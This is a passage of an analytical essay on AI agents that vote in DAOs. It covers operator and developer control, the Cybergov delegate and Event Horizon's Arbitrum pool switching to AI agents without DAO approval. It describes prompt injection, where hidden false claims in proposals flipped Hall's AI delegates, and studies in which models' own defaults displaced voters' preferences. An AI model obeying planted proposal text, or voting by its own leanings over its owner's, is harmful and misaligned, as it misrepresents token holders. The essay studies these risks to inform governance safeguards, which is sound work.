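Chen and colleagues prove that this combined loss can never be lower with AI representatives than with direct participation. The midpoint is the decision with the smallest sum of squared distances, so an imperfect AI can only move the group away from it or, with luck, leave it there. The group gains only by saving effort. In the example, using AIs is better for the pair if the effort of taking part directly would exceed about 1.45 for each of them on the same scale. This agrees with Buterin's case, which rests on how much effort it takes to pay attention.

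Unlike this model, a DAO has thousands of voters with unequal weights, and it usually picks one option instead of an average. Owners in a DAO could easily have a stronger incentive to tell their agents little, since a small holder who spends an hour instructing an agent will almost never change a result. Small holders' agents would then vote largely by default, which suits owners whose preferences happen to match the AI model's defaults but does little for the rest.

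## Control: who determines how an AI delegate votes

An agent that knows little about its owner votes largely according to its defaults. Other parties set most of these defaults, including the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the agent's instructions. They have some control over the agent's votes, in the sense that they can change those votes.

Control in this sense is separate from owning tokens. Suppose a thousand holders delegate 500,000 tokens to an agent whose operator (the person who sets its model, instructions, data sources and permissions) owns none. The operator can change the agent's vote from yes to no by editing one sentence of its instructions. The holders can't do this. Each can withdraw their own delegation, but that only reduces the agent's voting power.

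Proxy advisers have long influenced company votes without owning shares, by telling investment funds how they think the funds should vote. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (2025) reports that Malenko and Shen found in 2016 that a negative recommendation from one such adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), significantly reduces support for management's proposals. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall cites research suggesting that ISS may swing votes by 20 percentage points, and adds that ISS and its rival Glass Lewis have over 90% of the market. A fund can still overrule its adviser before it votes, but an AI delegate with permission to vote removes that step.

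### Who can change a vote

Cybergov, an AI delegate on the blockchain network Polkadot, is a useful case because its operator, Karim, has explained nearly every step. Karim proposed the agent in an application to the Web3 Foundation's delegation programme (*Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*), and the foundation gave it voting power. Three language models read the same brief on each proposal. Karim's instructions tell one model to prioritise Polkadot's growth and market position, another to look after the treasury and developer activity, and the third to guard security and decentralisation. If at least two models agree on yes or no, the agent votes that way. Otherwise it abstains.

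The developers of those models influence the votes without knowing that Cybergov exists, because a trained model has leanings of its own. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied when such leanings affect how a model votes on someone's behalf. They had GPT-4o invent 100 Americans with detailed biographies, and collected policies on which experts have no settled view. They first asked each of four models to answer yes or no to each policy, without describing a voter. Then they gave the model a biography and asked it either to predict that person's vote or to judge which vote would serve the person best.

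For the second task, the model scored both options from 0 to 100, in one version for each of six successive five-year periods. If *u*ₜ is an option's score in period *t*, its total is

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅

and the option with the higher total gets the vote. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The researchers then counted how often the vote matched the model's own answer:

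| Model | Predicting the person's vote | Judging the person's long-term interest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for increasing immigration to the United States, which the models favoured by default, rose from 59% to 92%. The people were imaginary and the models are now old, but the pattern matters for control because an operator who asks for judgment instead of prediction gives the developer influence, perhaps without intending to. *DAO-AI* requests this kind of judgment with its instruction to choose whatever maximises long-term growth.

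One argument for giving that instruction anyway is that it moved votes towards the experts on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination. However, the models' own answers already agreed with the experts on all five, so the experiment does not show whether the models used good judgment or their default answers happened to be right. Many DAO decisions, such as how much to spend on marketing, have no expert consensus.

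Models also differ in how they read DAO proposals. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals put to a vote on Snapshot between 2020 and 2023. They asked several models whether each proposal's wording nudged readers towards a particular vote. ChatGPT found no nudge in 53.3% of the proposals it assessed, Llama 3.1 in 57.9%, GPT-4o (accessed through OpenAI's API) in 64%, and Llama 3.3 in 72.5%. When a model found a nudge, it was almost always towards approval.

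Part of the spread comes from the set-up. Each figure covers only the proposals for which that model gave a usable answer, and Llama 3.3 was not given the simplest ballots. The OpenAI and Llama models also had different instructions, although the question about nudging was the same. The models labelled texts and cast no votes. Still, an operator who tells an agent to ignore salesmanship depends on the model to recognise it, and these models differed in how often they found it.

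The operator has the most direct control. One of Cybergov's models abstained and wrote, in a rationale posted under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, "my priority is to ensure that initiatives contribute to Polkadot's competitive advantage". That priority came from Karim. One person chose all three models, wrote their instructions and intends to replace the models as better ones appear, so using three models does not divide control among three parties.

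Karim's reason for having three was accuracy. As he explains in *Cybergov V0*, if each model is more likely right than wrong, a majority of three should do better than one. If each is right with probability *p* and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is about 65% when *p* is 60%. But the three models read the same brief, so their errors are not fully independent. If the brief leaves out a proposal's main flaw, all three will probably miss it.

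This also gives some control to whoever prepares the brief. At Cybergov, a separate language model first answers simple questions about the proposal, and the voting models work from the result. Karim left out linked documents because their owners can alter them later, and the agent abstains if a proposal relies heavily on such links. A forum member who liked the project pointed out that those documents often contain the budget and the detailed milestones. In *DAO-AI*, one tool scores the forum debate for sentiment and for support or opposition, and another fetches prices and deposits from the data services CoinMarketCap and DeFiLlama. A precise technical objection and a vague complaint may get similar scores, and an error at a data service would reach the agent as fact.

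The host, who runs the software and keeps the keys, can bypass all of this and cast a vote without running any model. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, describes the authority to sign blockchain transactions as a "bearer asset": like cash, it works for whoever has it. Karim took this seriously. The account that received the foundation's delegation is on a device with no network connection, and it lets separate accounts with narrower powers submit the votes. The program that queries the models runs on GitHub's public servers, and each vote carries a digital fingerprint of the inputs and outputs. Karim admits that he could forge the inputs, but says he could not do it without anyone being able to notice. Gaps in GitHub's numbering would also show if he had rerun a vote until he liked the answer. (Proving which model ran is a harder problem.)

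Proposal authors have no access to the agent, but they write what it reads. The options they vote for already do well with human voters. Balietti and colleagues found that an option the author voted for gets a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Part of this advantage comes from the author's own tokens. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, the advantage was 45.6 points with the author's tokens and 29.7 without them. Authors may back options that were going to win anyway, and Balietti and colleagues do not claim that the author's vote persuades anyone.

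An AI delegate that considers the running tally could give proposal authors the same advantage. On Snapshot proposals with at least ten voters, the author cast the first vote 54.2% of the time. If authors vote as early on-chain, the tally used by an agent like DeGov's, which gives it a 30% weight, will often include the author's vote.

Proposal authors can also influence an AI delegate in a way that they cannot influence a person. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the proposal as text and does not always distinguish between them, so a proposal can contain wording that the model treats as an instruction. Karim expected people to try this with Cybergov and wrote that he had not decided how to respond.

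### Hall's experiments

Hall tested how much the instructions and the proposal text can change an AI's recommendation. He founded Free Systems, a lab that studies AI and politics (Gilson, 2026, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*). The bank JPMorgan was reportedly replacing human proxy advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for $7 trillion of client assets, and Hall wanted to see how such a system might behave.

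Hall first built a delegate for himself with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He and the model wrote an account of his views on how companies should run, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a real shareholder proposal, chosen to be difficult, for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. When he added false claims about who supported the proposal, in text that a human reader would not have noticed, the delegate recommended voting yes. He writes that newer models often detect such additions, but not always.

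Hall then used another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate a proxy adviser. Its instructions set out ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying executives' pay to performance. When he ran it on 35 real shareholder proposals with the right instructions, its recommendations matched those of ISS on more than 90%.

This means at least 32 of the 35 proposals. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be from just under 80% to the high nineties. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions until they worked, and he reports no check on new proposals, which would probably have given a lower figure. The result is good evidence that a page of instructions can reproduce most of an established adviser's behaviour, but weaker evidence of exactly how much.

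Small changes in the instructions altered the rate of agreement "noticeably", though Hall gives no numbers. In one of his examples, the instructions emphasise either "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". These phrases express different values, so an agent ought to react to the difference, but this means that a couple of words from the operator can decide a political question. Hall likewise concludes that a bank that replaces its advisers with AI still has to choose the principles, and that some of the ideology moves into the instructions.

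An agent's output can also change when its prompt is reworded but keeps the same meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested this by having a model label data for business research. Changing the order of clauses in the prompt moved the results by between 8 and 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, and turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points compared with the original. Swapping in synonyms had little effect. Labelling differs from voting, but an operator who tidies up a prompt's grammar might accidentally change some votes.

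Finally, Hall tried to sway the ISS imitation openly, by reframing proposals. An AI without the ISS instructions was easy to persuade, but the imitation was much harder, which suggests that detailed instructions offer some protection. Hall still reversed its recommendation on one controversial proposal, about diversity reporting at Disney, by adding a section that claimed backing from large investors. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. DAO proposals have looser formats, so it might stand out less there.

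These results come from one person's informal testing on corporate votes, and Hall reports only two reversals in detail. He also discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects, and from Meta, which develops AI models. His conclusion does little to promote AI voting, since he says he won't let his delegate vote unsupervised again soon.

### The argument from configuration

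The worry about AI delegates and power amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI delegate holds votes in a DAO.
2. How it votes depends on its configuration, meaning its model, instructions and sources of information.
3. A few people set the configuration.
4. Token holders can neither detect a slanted configuration nor reverse it.
5. Therefore, those few people gain power over the DAO.

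The premises fare differently for a shared agent, such as DeGov's, and for a personal agent, such as a digital twin.

Some shared agents hold votes, but there is little evidence that they hold many. Karim said he would count Cybergov a success if even one holder other than the Web3 Foundation delegated to it. A personal agent holds only its owner's tokens, which for most people are too few to change a result. So the first premise is true but does not support the conclusion unless many personal agents depend on the same model.

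Hall's experiments and the four-model study give the second premise good support, since both show that configuration changes votes. However, most DAO votes are so one-sided that almost any sensible configuration gives the same answer. In *DAO-AI*, an AI matched 92.5% of outcomes with no knowledge of any particular voter. Configuration therefore matters mainly on the small number of proposals that divide people, though these may well be the ones an operator cares about.

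The third premise is true of a shared agent. One person configured Cybergov, and one company or team is behind each of the other known examples. The premise is false of a personal agent's instructions, because the owner writes them or at least supplies the preferences behind them, but it is still true of the agent's model. In one version of the plan for AI shareholder representatives by Fulay and colleagues, every investor's vote comes from the same model, and only the description of the investor's preferences varies. A change to that model can alter everybody's votes at once, and no investor can prevent this by rewriting their own description.

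The fourth premise is the weakest as it stands, because token holders can usually withdraw a delegation whenever they like. Doing so stops a slanted configuration from determining how their own tokens are voted. But they have to notice the slant first, and they may have delegated because they didn't want to follow the votes. If someone else made the delegation, as the Web3 Foundation did with Cybergov, ordinary holders have no delegation to withdraw. Withdrawing also does not undo decisions that the blockchain has already carried out.

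A slant is hard to notice from an agent's votes alone. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) simulated company boards of AI agents set to be trusting, neutral or sceptical towards AI. The boards differed only modestly on sound proposals but sharply on flawed ones that would delegate work to AI, which the trusting boards considered more feasible and less risky than the sceptical boards did. The neutral boards were generally closer to the trusting ones. A holder who reviewed an agent's record on sound proposals would learn little about how it votes on bad ones, including those that would give AI more power.

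There are also too few contested votes to show whether an agent favours its operator. Under 5% of the proposals in *DAO-AI* were contested, so an agent that votes on a hundred proposals a year might face five such votes. If a fair agent had a 50% chance of siding with its operator on each one, it would still side with the operator on at least four of the five in about 19% of years, so a holder who saw four out of five could not conclude much.

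The owner of a personal agent is better placed, since they know their own opinions and can correct the instructions. But they may not do so. Only eight of 91 users on Habermolt revised anything their agent had written.

So the argument is fairly strong against a shared agent with many votes and inattentive delegators. It applies to a personal agent only at the level of the model and the information it receives.

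Even with a shared agent, whether anyone gains power depends on what the agent replaces. One person also decides how a human delegate votes, and token holders can't inspect that person's mind or edit their principles. If holders move their tokens from a human delegate to an AI delegate, control passes from that delegate to the AI's operator and may not become more concentrated. If the tokens weren't being used to vote before, the operator gains power at the expense of everyone who was already voting. In both cases, the developer, data suppliers and skilled proposal writers can influence the AI's reasoning in ways they couldn't influence a human delegate's, or could only to a lesser extent.

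Benedict, Sullivan and Gill (2022) warned in *Governance Challenges of AI-enabled Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that DAOs displace or eliminate human decision-makers and that adding AI would increase the disruption. Cybergov, however, suggests that people still make the decisions, but earlier, when they choose a model or write an instruction.

### A constitution in place of code

Nathan Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, argues that AI could take power away from technicians. He has long criticised what he calls "implicit feudalism", in which whoever runs an online community's software also rules the community. Running a server takes expertise, so experts and the people who employ them end up in charge. Schneider has seen this problem at Social.coop, a cooperative social network whose technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions but sometimes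 does so slowly or not at all.

Schneider's earlier remedy was software with fixed rules. Members would assemble ready-made modules, such as one for referendums or one for choosing people by lot, and the software would carry out the results without anyone's permission. DAOs work much like this. Schneider now finds that such systems are hard to build, that people learn to exploit the literal wording of the rules, and that any moderately complex system puts the experts back in control.

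Schneider suggests giving each community a "constitutional agent". Members write a constitution in ordinary language, covering both procedures and the community's values, and an AI agent with administrative powers carries it out. The constitution might set the majority needed to amend it and allow a supermajority to overrule the agent. Anyone who can read could then understand the rules and propose a change to them. He was partly persuaded by Anthropic's use of a long, readable essay to shape how its Claude models behave.

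This answers part of the argument from configuration. If members write the instructions, the third premise is no longer true of them. Far fewer token holders can work with a contract in Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, than with a page of English. Hall's finding that detailed principles made an agent harder to sway also supports Schneider's argument.

Schneider himself acknowledges that models have biases from their training and design, and he cites his own group's research arguing that AI in governance probably just shifts people's effort to managing the bots. He hopes that a well-written constitution could compensate for the biases, but he has not tested this. The results from *From Delegates to Trustees* suggest, however, that the more a text leaves to the model's judgment, the more the model's defaults may determine the decision. For example, an instruction to respect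 "the spirit of the community" leaves a good deal to the developer.

Technicians would also keep more power than the plan implies. Somebody still has to run the agent, give it the current constitution and manage its keys, and that person could secretly supply a different text. A fixed-rule program gives the same output for the same input, while an AI agent may interpret the same clause differently on two occasions. Schneider accepts this variation in exchange for flexibility, which is easier to do when the agent moderates a discussion group than when it controls a treasury worth millions.

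DAOs could adopt the constitution only to govern how an AI delegate votes, and keep using a smart contract to count votes and move money. Blockful's 2024 prototype came close to this, but its agents also needed a bias prompt, because the ENS constitution alone would not have specified which projects to prefer.

### Opening up the instructions

The simplest remedy is to publish an agent's instructions. In *HSP-XXX*, a discussion on NEAR's governance forum, one member asked for AI delegates "where everyone can inspect what is their prompt". Blockful's *AI Delegate Manifesto* goes further and presents open bias as a feature, arguing that people can choose sensibly between agents whose leanings they know. Karim has published Cybergov's code and prompts, so a sceptic could run old proposals through them and look for a slant. They could also make up as many difficult proposals as they like, which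 helps with the shortage of contested votes.

Published instructions don't reveal the model's leanings, so a reader cannot predict from them alone how the agent will vote. They also help people who want to manipulate the agent. A proposal's author who can copy the agent can keep rewriting the proposal in private until the copy votes yes. Hall expects proposal writers to test their wording on the major models this way. A secret prompt would make that harder, but it would also require token holders to trust the operator completely, which seems the worse risk for an agent that holds other people's votes.

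Publishing an AI delegate's instructions doesn't give readers the right to change them. Karim invites suggestions for better prompts and lets people ask in public for a second vote when the models "output nonsense", but he decides what to accept. A DAO could instead require a vote on changes, and could record a fingerprint of the approved instructions on the blockchain so that anyone could check whether the operator's published text still matched. Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum ran into trouble over a change that, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, the community had not authorised.

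Voting on an agent's instructions would take less effort than voting on every proposal, since one decision about principles can settle dozens of later votes. But if all token holders can vote on the instructions, the largest will decide them, even for an agent that small holders may have chosen as a counterweight. Limiting the vote to the agent's delegators would be fairer to them, though the largest delegator could still dominate. The rule would also have to cover the model and the data sources, because an operator who isn't allowed to edit the prompt can still change the agent's votes by switching to another model.

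Hall proposes that AI companies warn users when a recommendation depends on the proposal's wording. An agent could check for this by rewriting the proposal in, say, ten equivalent ways and deciding how it would vote on each version. If the votes split six to four, the wording would be deciding the outcome, and the agent could abstain or ask its owner. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the same kind of check for researchers who use AI to label data. The extra runs would cost little compared with the sums that many DAO proposals involve.

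The check would detect accidental errors better than manipulation. A false claim that large investors support a proposal would remain in all ten rewrites and could mislead the agent every time. To counter this, Hall suggests instructing the agent to disregard who supports a proposal and look at what it would require. Rewording would also not expose an operator's bias, because an agent firmly instructed to favour its operator's projects would give the same answer to every version.

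## Consent: the Arbitrum voting pool that switched from people to AI agents

An operator can change who decides the votes, as well as the prompt or model. In 2025 Event Horizon, the team behind the voting pool at Arbitrum, replaced the pool's human decision-makers with AI agents. Arbitrum's DAO had lent the pool its voting power to bring in more people, and the DAO had not voted on the switch. The dispute that followed is the best-documented live case of AI agents voting in a DAO.

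### What the DAO agreed to

A person with $500 worth of ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, has little reason to vote. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) proposed giving such people more influence. The DAO would delegate 7 million ARB from its treasury to a pool for one year. Anyone could join by claiming a free "Voter Pass" and passing a check meant to keep out fake accounts, even if they owned no ARB. Members would vote among themselves on each Arbitrum proposal, and the pool would cast all 7 million votes for the winning option.

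Event Horizon called this "implicit delegation", because members who didn't vote left their share of the voting power to those who did. If *n* members vote, each has an average share of 7,000,000/*n* ARB, which is 700,000 ARB with ten voters and 7,000 with a thousand. Event Horizon expected low turnout to correct itself, because a newcomer has a lot of influence when few others vote.

The DAO approved the plan in September 2024. Most of the delegates who explained their votes in the forum thread *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* considered it a reasonable experiment. One of them, SEEDGov, noted that 7 million ARB was barely 7% of the quorum for an on-chain proposal. Another delegate, pedrob, voted against the plan, arguing that ARB holders lose money if they vote badly, while the pool's members might have nothing at stake. Event Horizon replied that the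 same worry applies to every delegate.

The plan included some safeguards. A group of keyholders held the tokens and could force the pool to abstain, but couldn't choose its vote. The DAO could take the tokens back at any time through a Snapshot vote, and the delegation needed a new vote to continue after the first year. Event Horizon received a grant of 200,000 ARB and set aside 40,000 of it for twice-yearly reports on participation.

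None of these safeguards dealt with how the pool reached its decisions. The security firm OpenZeppelin had examined the plan before the on-chain vote. Its *Event Horizon Proposal Review* points out that Event Horizon's software for counting members' votes ran outside the blockchain and that nobody else could inspect it. Event Horizon promised to document the system, but it could still replace the software without the DAO's approval.

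### From people to agents

The pool averaged 10 to 15 voters per proposal in its first six months, according to Event Horizon's half-way report, *The mission*. The team had estimated a few thousand and called the result "not good". The low turnout also made the pool easy to capture. Just before the switch, someone flooded it with fake accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. Only about 30 accounts voted that time.

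After several dozen calls with users, Event Horizon concluded that extra influence didn't make up for the work of following the DAO, so it gave each member an AI agent. Members answered a few questions in under two minutes, and their agents then voted on every proposal until told otherwise. Within two weeks the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150. Members could preview their agent's vote and override it, but they now had to do so by chatting with the agent. Event Horizon could read these chats and freeze any agents that looked fake. It accepted that this centralised the pool, and argued that access was "a free privilege and not a right".

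The team argued that having more genuine agents would protect the pool, because an attacker facing a thousand of them would need hundreds of fake ones. This is true only when the genuine agents largely agree. If 150 genuine agents split 80 to 70, eleven fake agents can reverse the result.

Event Horizon maintained that its mandate had not changed, because its task had always been to increase the number of people with a voice in the DAO. It argued that a thousand agents that were 95% accurate would represent people better than ten humans voting for themselves. The argument is serious, but it depends on the agents' accuracy, and the 95% figure was hypothetical. Event Horizon planned to ask members whether their agents had voted as they wished, and otherwise to assume that anyone who kept using an agent was satisfied with it, which would include members who had forgotten about their agents.

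The switch also fits poorly with the text that the DAO approved, which promised "thousands more minds and ideas" and said that implicit delegation gives influence to "people showing up to vote". Because an agent votes every time, the extra influence went to anyone who had once answered a short questionnaire.

### What a count of voters measures

Most of the participation figures come from Event Horizon's own reports. Others come from the delegate SEEDGov and from pages that show the pool's internal votes, such as hvax.eth (2025), in *[ARBITRUM] Consolidate Idle USDC to the ATMC’s Stablecoin Balance* and Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC’s ETH Treasury*.

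| Period | Votes in the pool | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | 10 to 15 per proposal | Event Horizon |
| December 2024 | 18 | SEEDGov |
| Soon after the switch | 90 and 96 on two proposals | Event Horizon |
| Spring 2025 | 191 in a poll about the quorum | Event Horizon |
| July 2025 | 222 | hvax.eth |
| Around October 2025 | 381 and 384 on two proposals | Goverland, Goverland |
| November–December 2025 | 385 | Goverland |

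People who vote by hand have to act each time, so their turnout shows how many paid attention to that proposal, while turnout among agents mainly shows how many agents people have set up and left running. The last three votes in the table concerned a transfer of treasury funds, council members' pay and a council election. Their totals are almost identical, whereas human turnout would probably have varied more.

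The agents also may not each represent a different person. SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 agents active in the spring, given that only 18 people had voted in December. Event Horizon admitted that it couldn't be certain each agent had a different person behind it.

A more useful measure would be the number of verified people who had instructed their agent, or checked its vote, in the past month. Event Horizon's records contain little information about this. In its summary of the 96-vote proposal, Event Horizon describes a handful of the 17 votes against as "forced", apparently meaning that owners had told their agents how to vote. Even the small early counts are hard to check. For one treasury proposal, Event Horizon summarised nine voters' reasons, only two of which were objections, yet reported that the pool had voted against.

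The half-way report also inflates participation by dividing the pool's power among its agents. It assigns each voter in the pool about 43,000 ARB and concludes that the number of Arbitrum voters with more than 1,000 ARB had risen from 280 to about 430. But the pool cast a single all-or-nothing vote, so the DAO had gained one large voter, regardless of how many agents were in the pool.

*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* contrasts the 10 to 15 human voters with a target of 2,625 and says that agents raised the number to between 80 and 90. The figure of 10 to 15 matches Event Horizon's report. The plan the DAO approved mentions only "hundreds" of members, not 2,625. That target may come from Event Horizon's first draft, which would have released the tokens in stages as membership and turnout grew. The figure of 80 to 90 is roughly right for the first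 weeks after the switch, but later totals were over four times as high. The blog post also says that the agents processed over $204 million in votes. If Event Horizon calculated this as it did its earlier totals, it counted the value of the same tokens again for every proposal.

### The vote on the pool's future

L2BEAT, which analyses networks like Arbitrum and also acts as a delegate, had voted for the pool in 2024. By May 2025 the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the borrowed tokens. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave the DAO three options: accept the switch and keep the delegation at 7 million ARB, accept it and cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB, or end the delegation.

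L2BEAT liked the idea of AI agents but thought the DAO should approve them. It chose 100,000 ARB because a delegate with that much ARB still has some influence but can't decide a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal and let the delegates choose the amount.

Most critics argued that Event Horizon's mandate did not cover the switch to agents. SEEDGov said that Event Horizon, with 7 million votes, should have consulted the DAO before changing course. Curia and Kpk, two delegates who wanted to end the delegation, thought that Event Horizon should apply again with its new plan. A new application had the advantage that the DAO would judge the agents on their own, without the goodwill left over from a project about small holders. Another participant in the thread also objected to the loss of responsibility, since a human delegate at least answers for the vote.

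Supporters of the cut saw it as a way to continue the experiment safely. GFX Labs (2025) doubted that AI agents would work but was willing to find out, and noted that the DAO could add votes later. Some delegates thought 100,000 ARB was too little for a real test. One of them voted for the cut but said that 500,000 to 1 million ARB would have been better.

The strongest argument for keeping the delegation of 7 million ARB was that it helped the DAO reach quorum. The DAO had trouble meeting its quorum for constitutional changes and was about to vote on lowering it from 5% to 4.5% of the votable supply. With about 4.3 billion votable tokens, that would reduce the requirement by 21.5 million ARB, but removing 7 million reliable votes would offset about a third of the reduction. The delegate JoJo disliked the switch to agents but at first favoured keeping the delegation for this reason. According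 to *June 2025 voting* (2025), JoJo later decided that the DAO should deal with its quorum problem separately and voted to cut the delegation.

JoJo's second view seems right. A quorum is meant to ensure that enough token holders take an interest in a decision. Treasury tokens voted by agents can meet the quorum without any holder paying attention, and a DAO that comes to depend on those tokens will find it hard to take them back from an operator who breaks the terms.

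The Snapshot vote closed on 5 June 2025. The cut to 100,000 ARB received the most votes, and turnout exceeded 3% of the votable supply. The keyholders then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the proposal's thread.

Event Horizon moved on to building AI tools for delegates. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI] Working Group* held its first call on the day the vote closed. The resulting plan, Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, included models that imitate leading delegates and software that scores grant applications. Daveytea of x23.ai warned against giving a large delegation to one provider and suggested testing several competing agents. Event Horizon answered that it wanted to build its own product and that others could start a wider programme.

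The pool kept voting internally on Arbitrum's proposals. It backed a candidate for a council's 2026 term, according to hvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] Tim Chang reconfirmation for AGV council*. *Lessons Learned* is therefore wrong to say that the end of the delegation effectively ended the initiative.

### Three acts of consent

Agreeing to a delegate, agreeing to an AI delegate and agreeing to a later change in its design are separate decisions. In September 2024 Arbitrum's DAO agreed only to the first, delegating to a pool whose members would decide how it voted.

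Human delegates change their minds without asking permission, but this pool needed fresh consent to change its method because the DAO had chosen it for that method. The DAO had no particular faith in the members' judgment, since it didn't know who they would be. It lent them votes so that more people would take part. Once agents took over the voting, the DAO was still lending the votes but no longer had that reason to.

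The DAO's silence is poor evidence that it consented to the switch. Event Horizon could point out that it announced the switch on the forum and that the DAO left the tokens in place for about two months, when it could have recalled them at any time. But most token holders don't follow the forum, and Event Horizon had itself given that inattention as its reason for using agents.

In June 2025, the DAO agreed to an AI delegate with 100,000 ARB. The ballot combined approval of the agents with the size of the delegation, so it showed little about how much power voters thought agents should have. Voters also had no option to keep the 7 million ARB in the pool and have people decide the votes again.

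The June vote did not settle what would happen if Event Horizon changed the agents again. In the weeks after the switch, the team began feeding forum discussions to the agents, and it was considering adding members' social media feeds. It could also replace the model or rewrite the opening questions. Any of these changes could affect votes, and a vote in favour of "agentic governance" doesn't show which of them the voters would have accepted.

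The members' consent is separate from the DAO's, because the DAO owned the tokens while the members directed them. A member who sets up an agent agrees to let it represent them but can't authorise it to use the DAO's tokens, and the DAO's approval doesn't show that the member still wants the agent to vote. Members also had to accept that the pool might vote against their wishes. In the autumn 2025 vote on council pay, Goverland shows 229 votes in favour, 123 against and 32 abstentions. Under the winner-take-all rule, the pool would cast all its voting power in favour. Event Horizon has proposed using ScopeLift's software to split the pool's vote in proportion to the members' votes.

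### Expiry dates and renewal votes

The DAO recalled nearly all the tokens three months before the one-year term ended, so the expiry could affect only the remaining 100,000 ARB. Yet *Lessons Learned* credits the term with forcing the DAO to make a conscious choice and says that the community declined to renew.

A recall works only if someone notices a problem and proposes a vote. At Arbitrum this was L2BEAT, which had been in touch with Event Horizon for months. An expiry date doesn't depend on anyone noticing, so it is more useful in a DAO where few people pay attention. In 2024 the delegate 404 DAO and krst of L2BEAT insisted that the delegation should end after a year unless the DAO voted to continue it. Event Horizon would have preferred it to continue unless the DAO objected, because a renewal vote might require a lot of lobbying just to keep a successful project going. Lobbying does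 take work, but under 404 DAO's rule the operator has to do it, and the operator has the most to gain from renewal and knows the project best.

A fixed end date doesn't stop an operator from switching to agents mid-term. Event Horizon did so about half-way through its term, and without L2BEAT's proposal its agents could have directed 7 million ARB for another three months or more. A DAO could address this by cutting the delegation early when certain changes occur. If the operator replaced human voters with AI, for example, the delegation would drop to a small amount until the DAO approved the change. The rule should not require a vote on every software update, because that would create the workload that agents are meant to reduce. A new model or rewritten instructions might instead require public notice and a week for objections.

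Members' agents could also expire, and stop voting after, say, 90 days without contact from their owners. Forgotten agents would then no longer affect decisions or be counted. The number of votes would fall, perhaps a long way, but it would better reflect how many people were taking part. Event Horizon, however, presented it as an advantage that agents "continue to vote in perpetuity", because established agents make fake ones less influential.

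A renewal vote also needs a rule about who may vote. Event Horizon's pool put L2BEAT's proposal to its own members, as it did with other Arbitrum proposals. An AI delegate with millions of borrowed votes could vote to keep them. The simplest rule would be to exclude borrowed tokens from any decision about the loan.

### Whether the agents decided a vote

There is no documented case of the pool's agents changing the outcome of an Arbitrum vote. With 7 million ARB, the pool could reverse a result only if the margin among all other votes were smaller than that. In a vote with 129 million ARB taking part, about 3% of the votable supply, the other votes would have to split more closely than about 53 to 47, and few DAO votes are that close.

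The nearest thing to evidence comes from a team that ran in an election to choose who would allocate grants. In *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, the team complained that Event Horizon's actions had "affected us", but did not say that it had lost the election because of them or whether agents were involved. It praised Event Horizon for deciding to stay out of future elections, but the pool held an internal vote on a council election in November 2025. Researchers could check whether the pool has changed any outcomes since the switch by subtracting its votes from each result.

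Event Horizon had offered to make the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote. This would stop the pool from determining whether yes or no got more votes, but Arbitrum counts abstentions towards the quorum. If a proposal had majority support but was 5 million ARB short of the quorum, the pool could still make it pass by abstaining.

The case is also weak evidence of how well AI agents represent people, since nobody compared the agents' votes with what their owners wanted. It is better evidence about consent, because many delegates objected to how Event Horizon made the switch even when they liked the idea of agents. But they were judging other things too, including the original pool's failure to attract many people, which GFX Labs gave as a reason for cutting the delegation. The DAO might have made the cut even if Event Horizon had asked permission first.

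## Centralisation: when many voters rely on the same AI

Event Horizon's pool contained about 385 agents by the end of 2025. Its votes may reflect fewer separate judgements than that, because agents with the same model and similar instructions may reach the same answer for the same reasons. A DAO can gain hundreds of voters while fewer people or programs decide its votes.

### Tokens, votes and judgement

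Tokens are centralised when a few holders own most of them. Votes are centralised when a few voters or delegates cast most of them in a decision, whoever owns the tokens. Judgement is centralised when a few people or programs work out how most of the votes should go. Suppose a thousand people own equal numbers of tokens and each has a personal agent that votes from its owner's wallet. Neither the tokens nor the votes are centralised, but judgement is centralised if all the agents run on one model that makes little use of what their owners told it.

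Most statistics describe tokens. The Nakamoto coefficient is the fewest parties who together hold a majority. If 100 wallets hold one token each, it is 51. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the tokens are spread. For parties with shares *s*ᵢ of the total, it is

*H* = −Σ *s*ᵢ log₂ *s*ᵢ

in units called bits. It is zero when one party owns everything and log₂ *n* when *n* parties own equal shares, so the 100 wallets score 6.64 bits.

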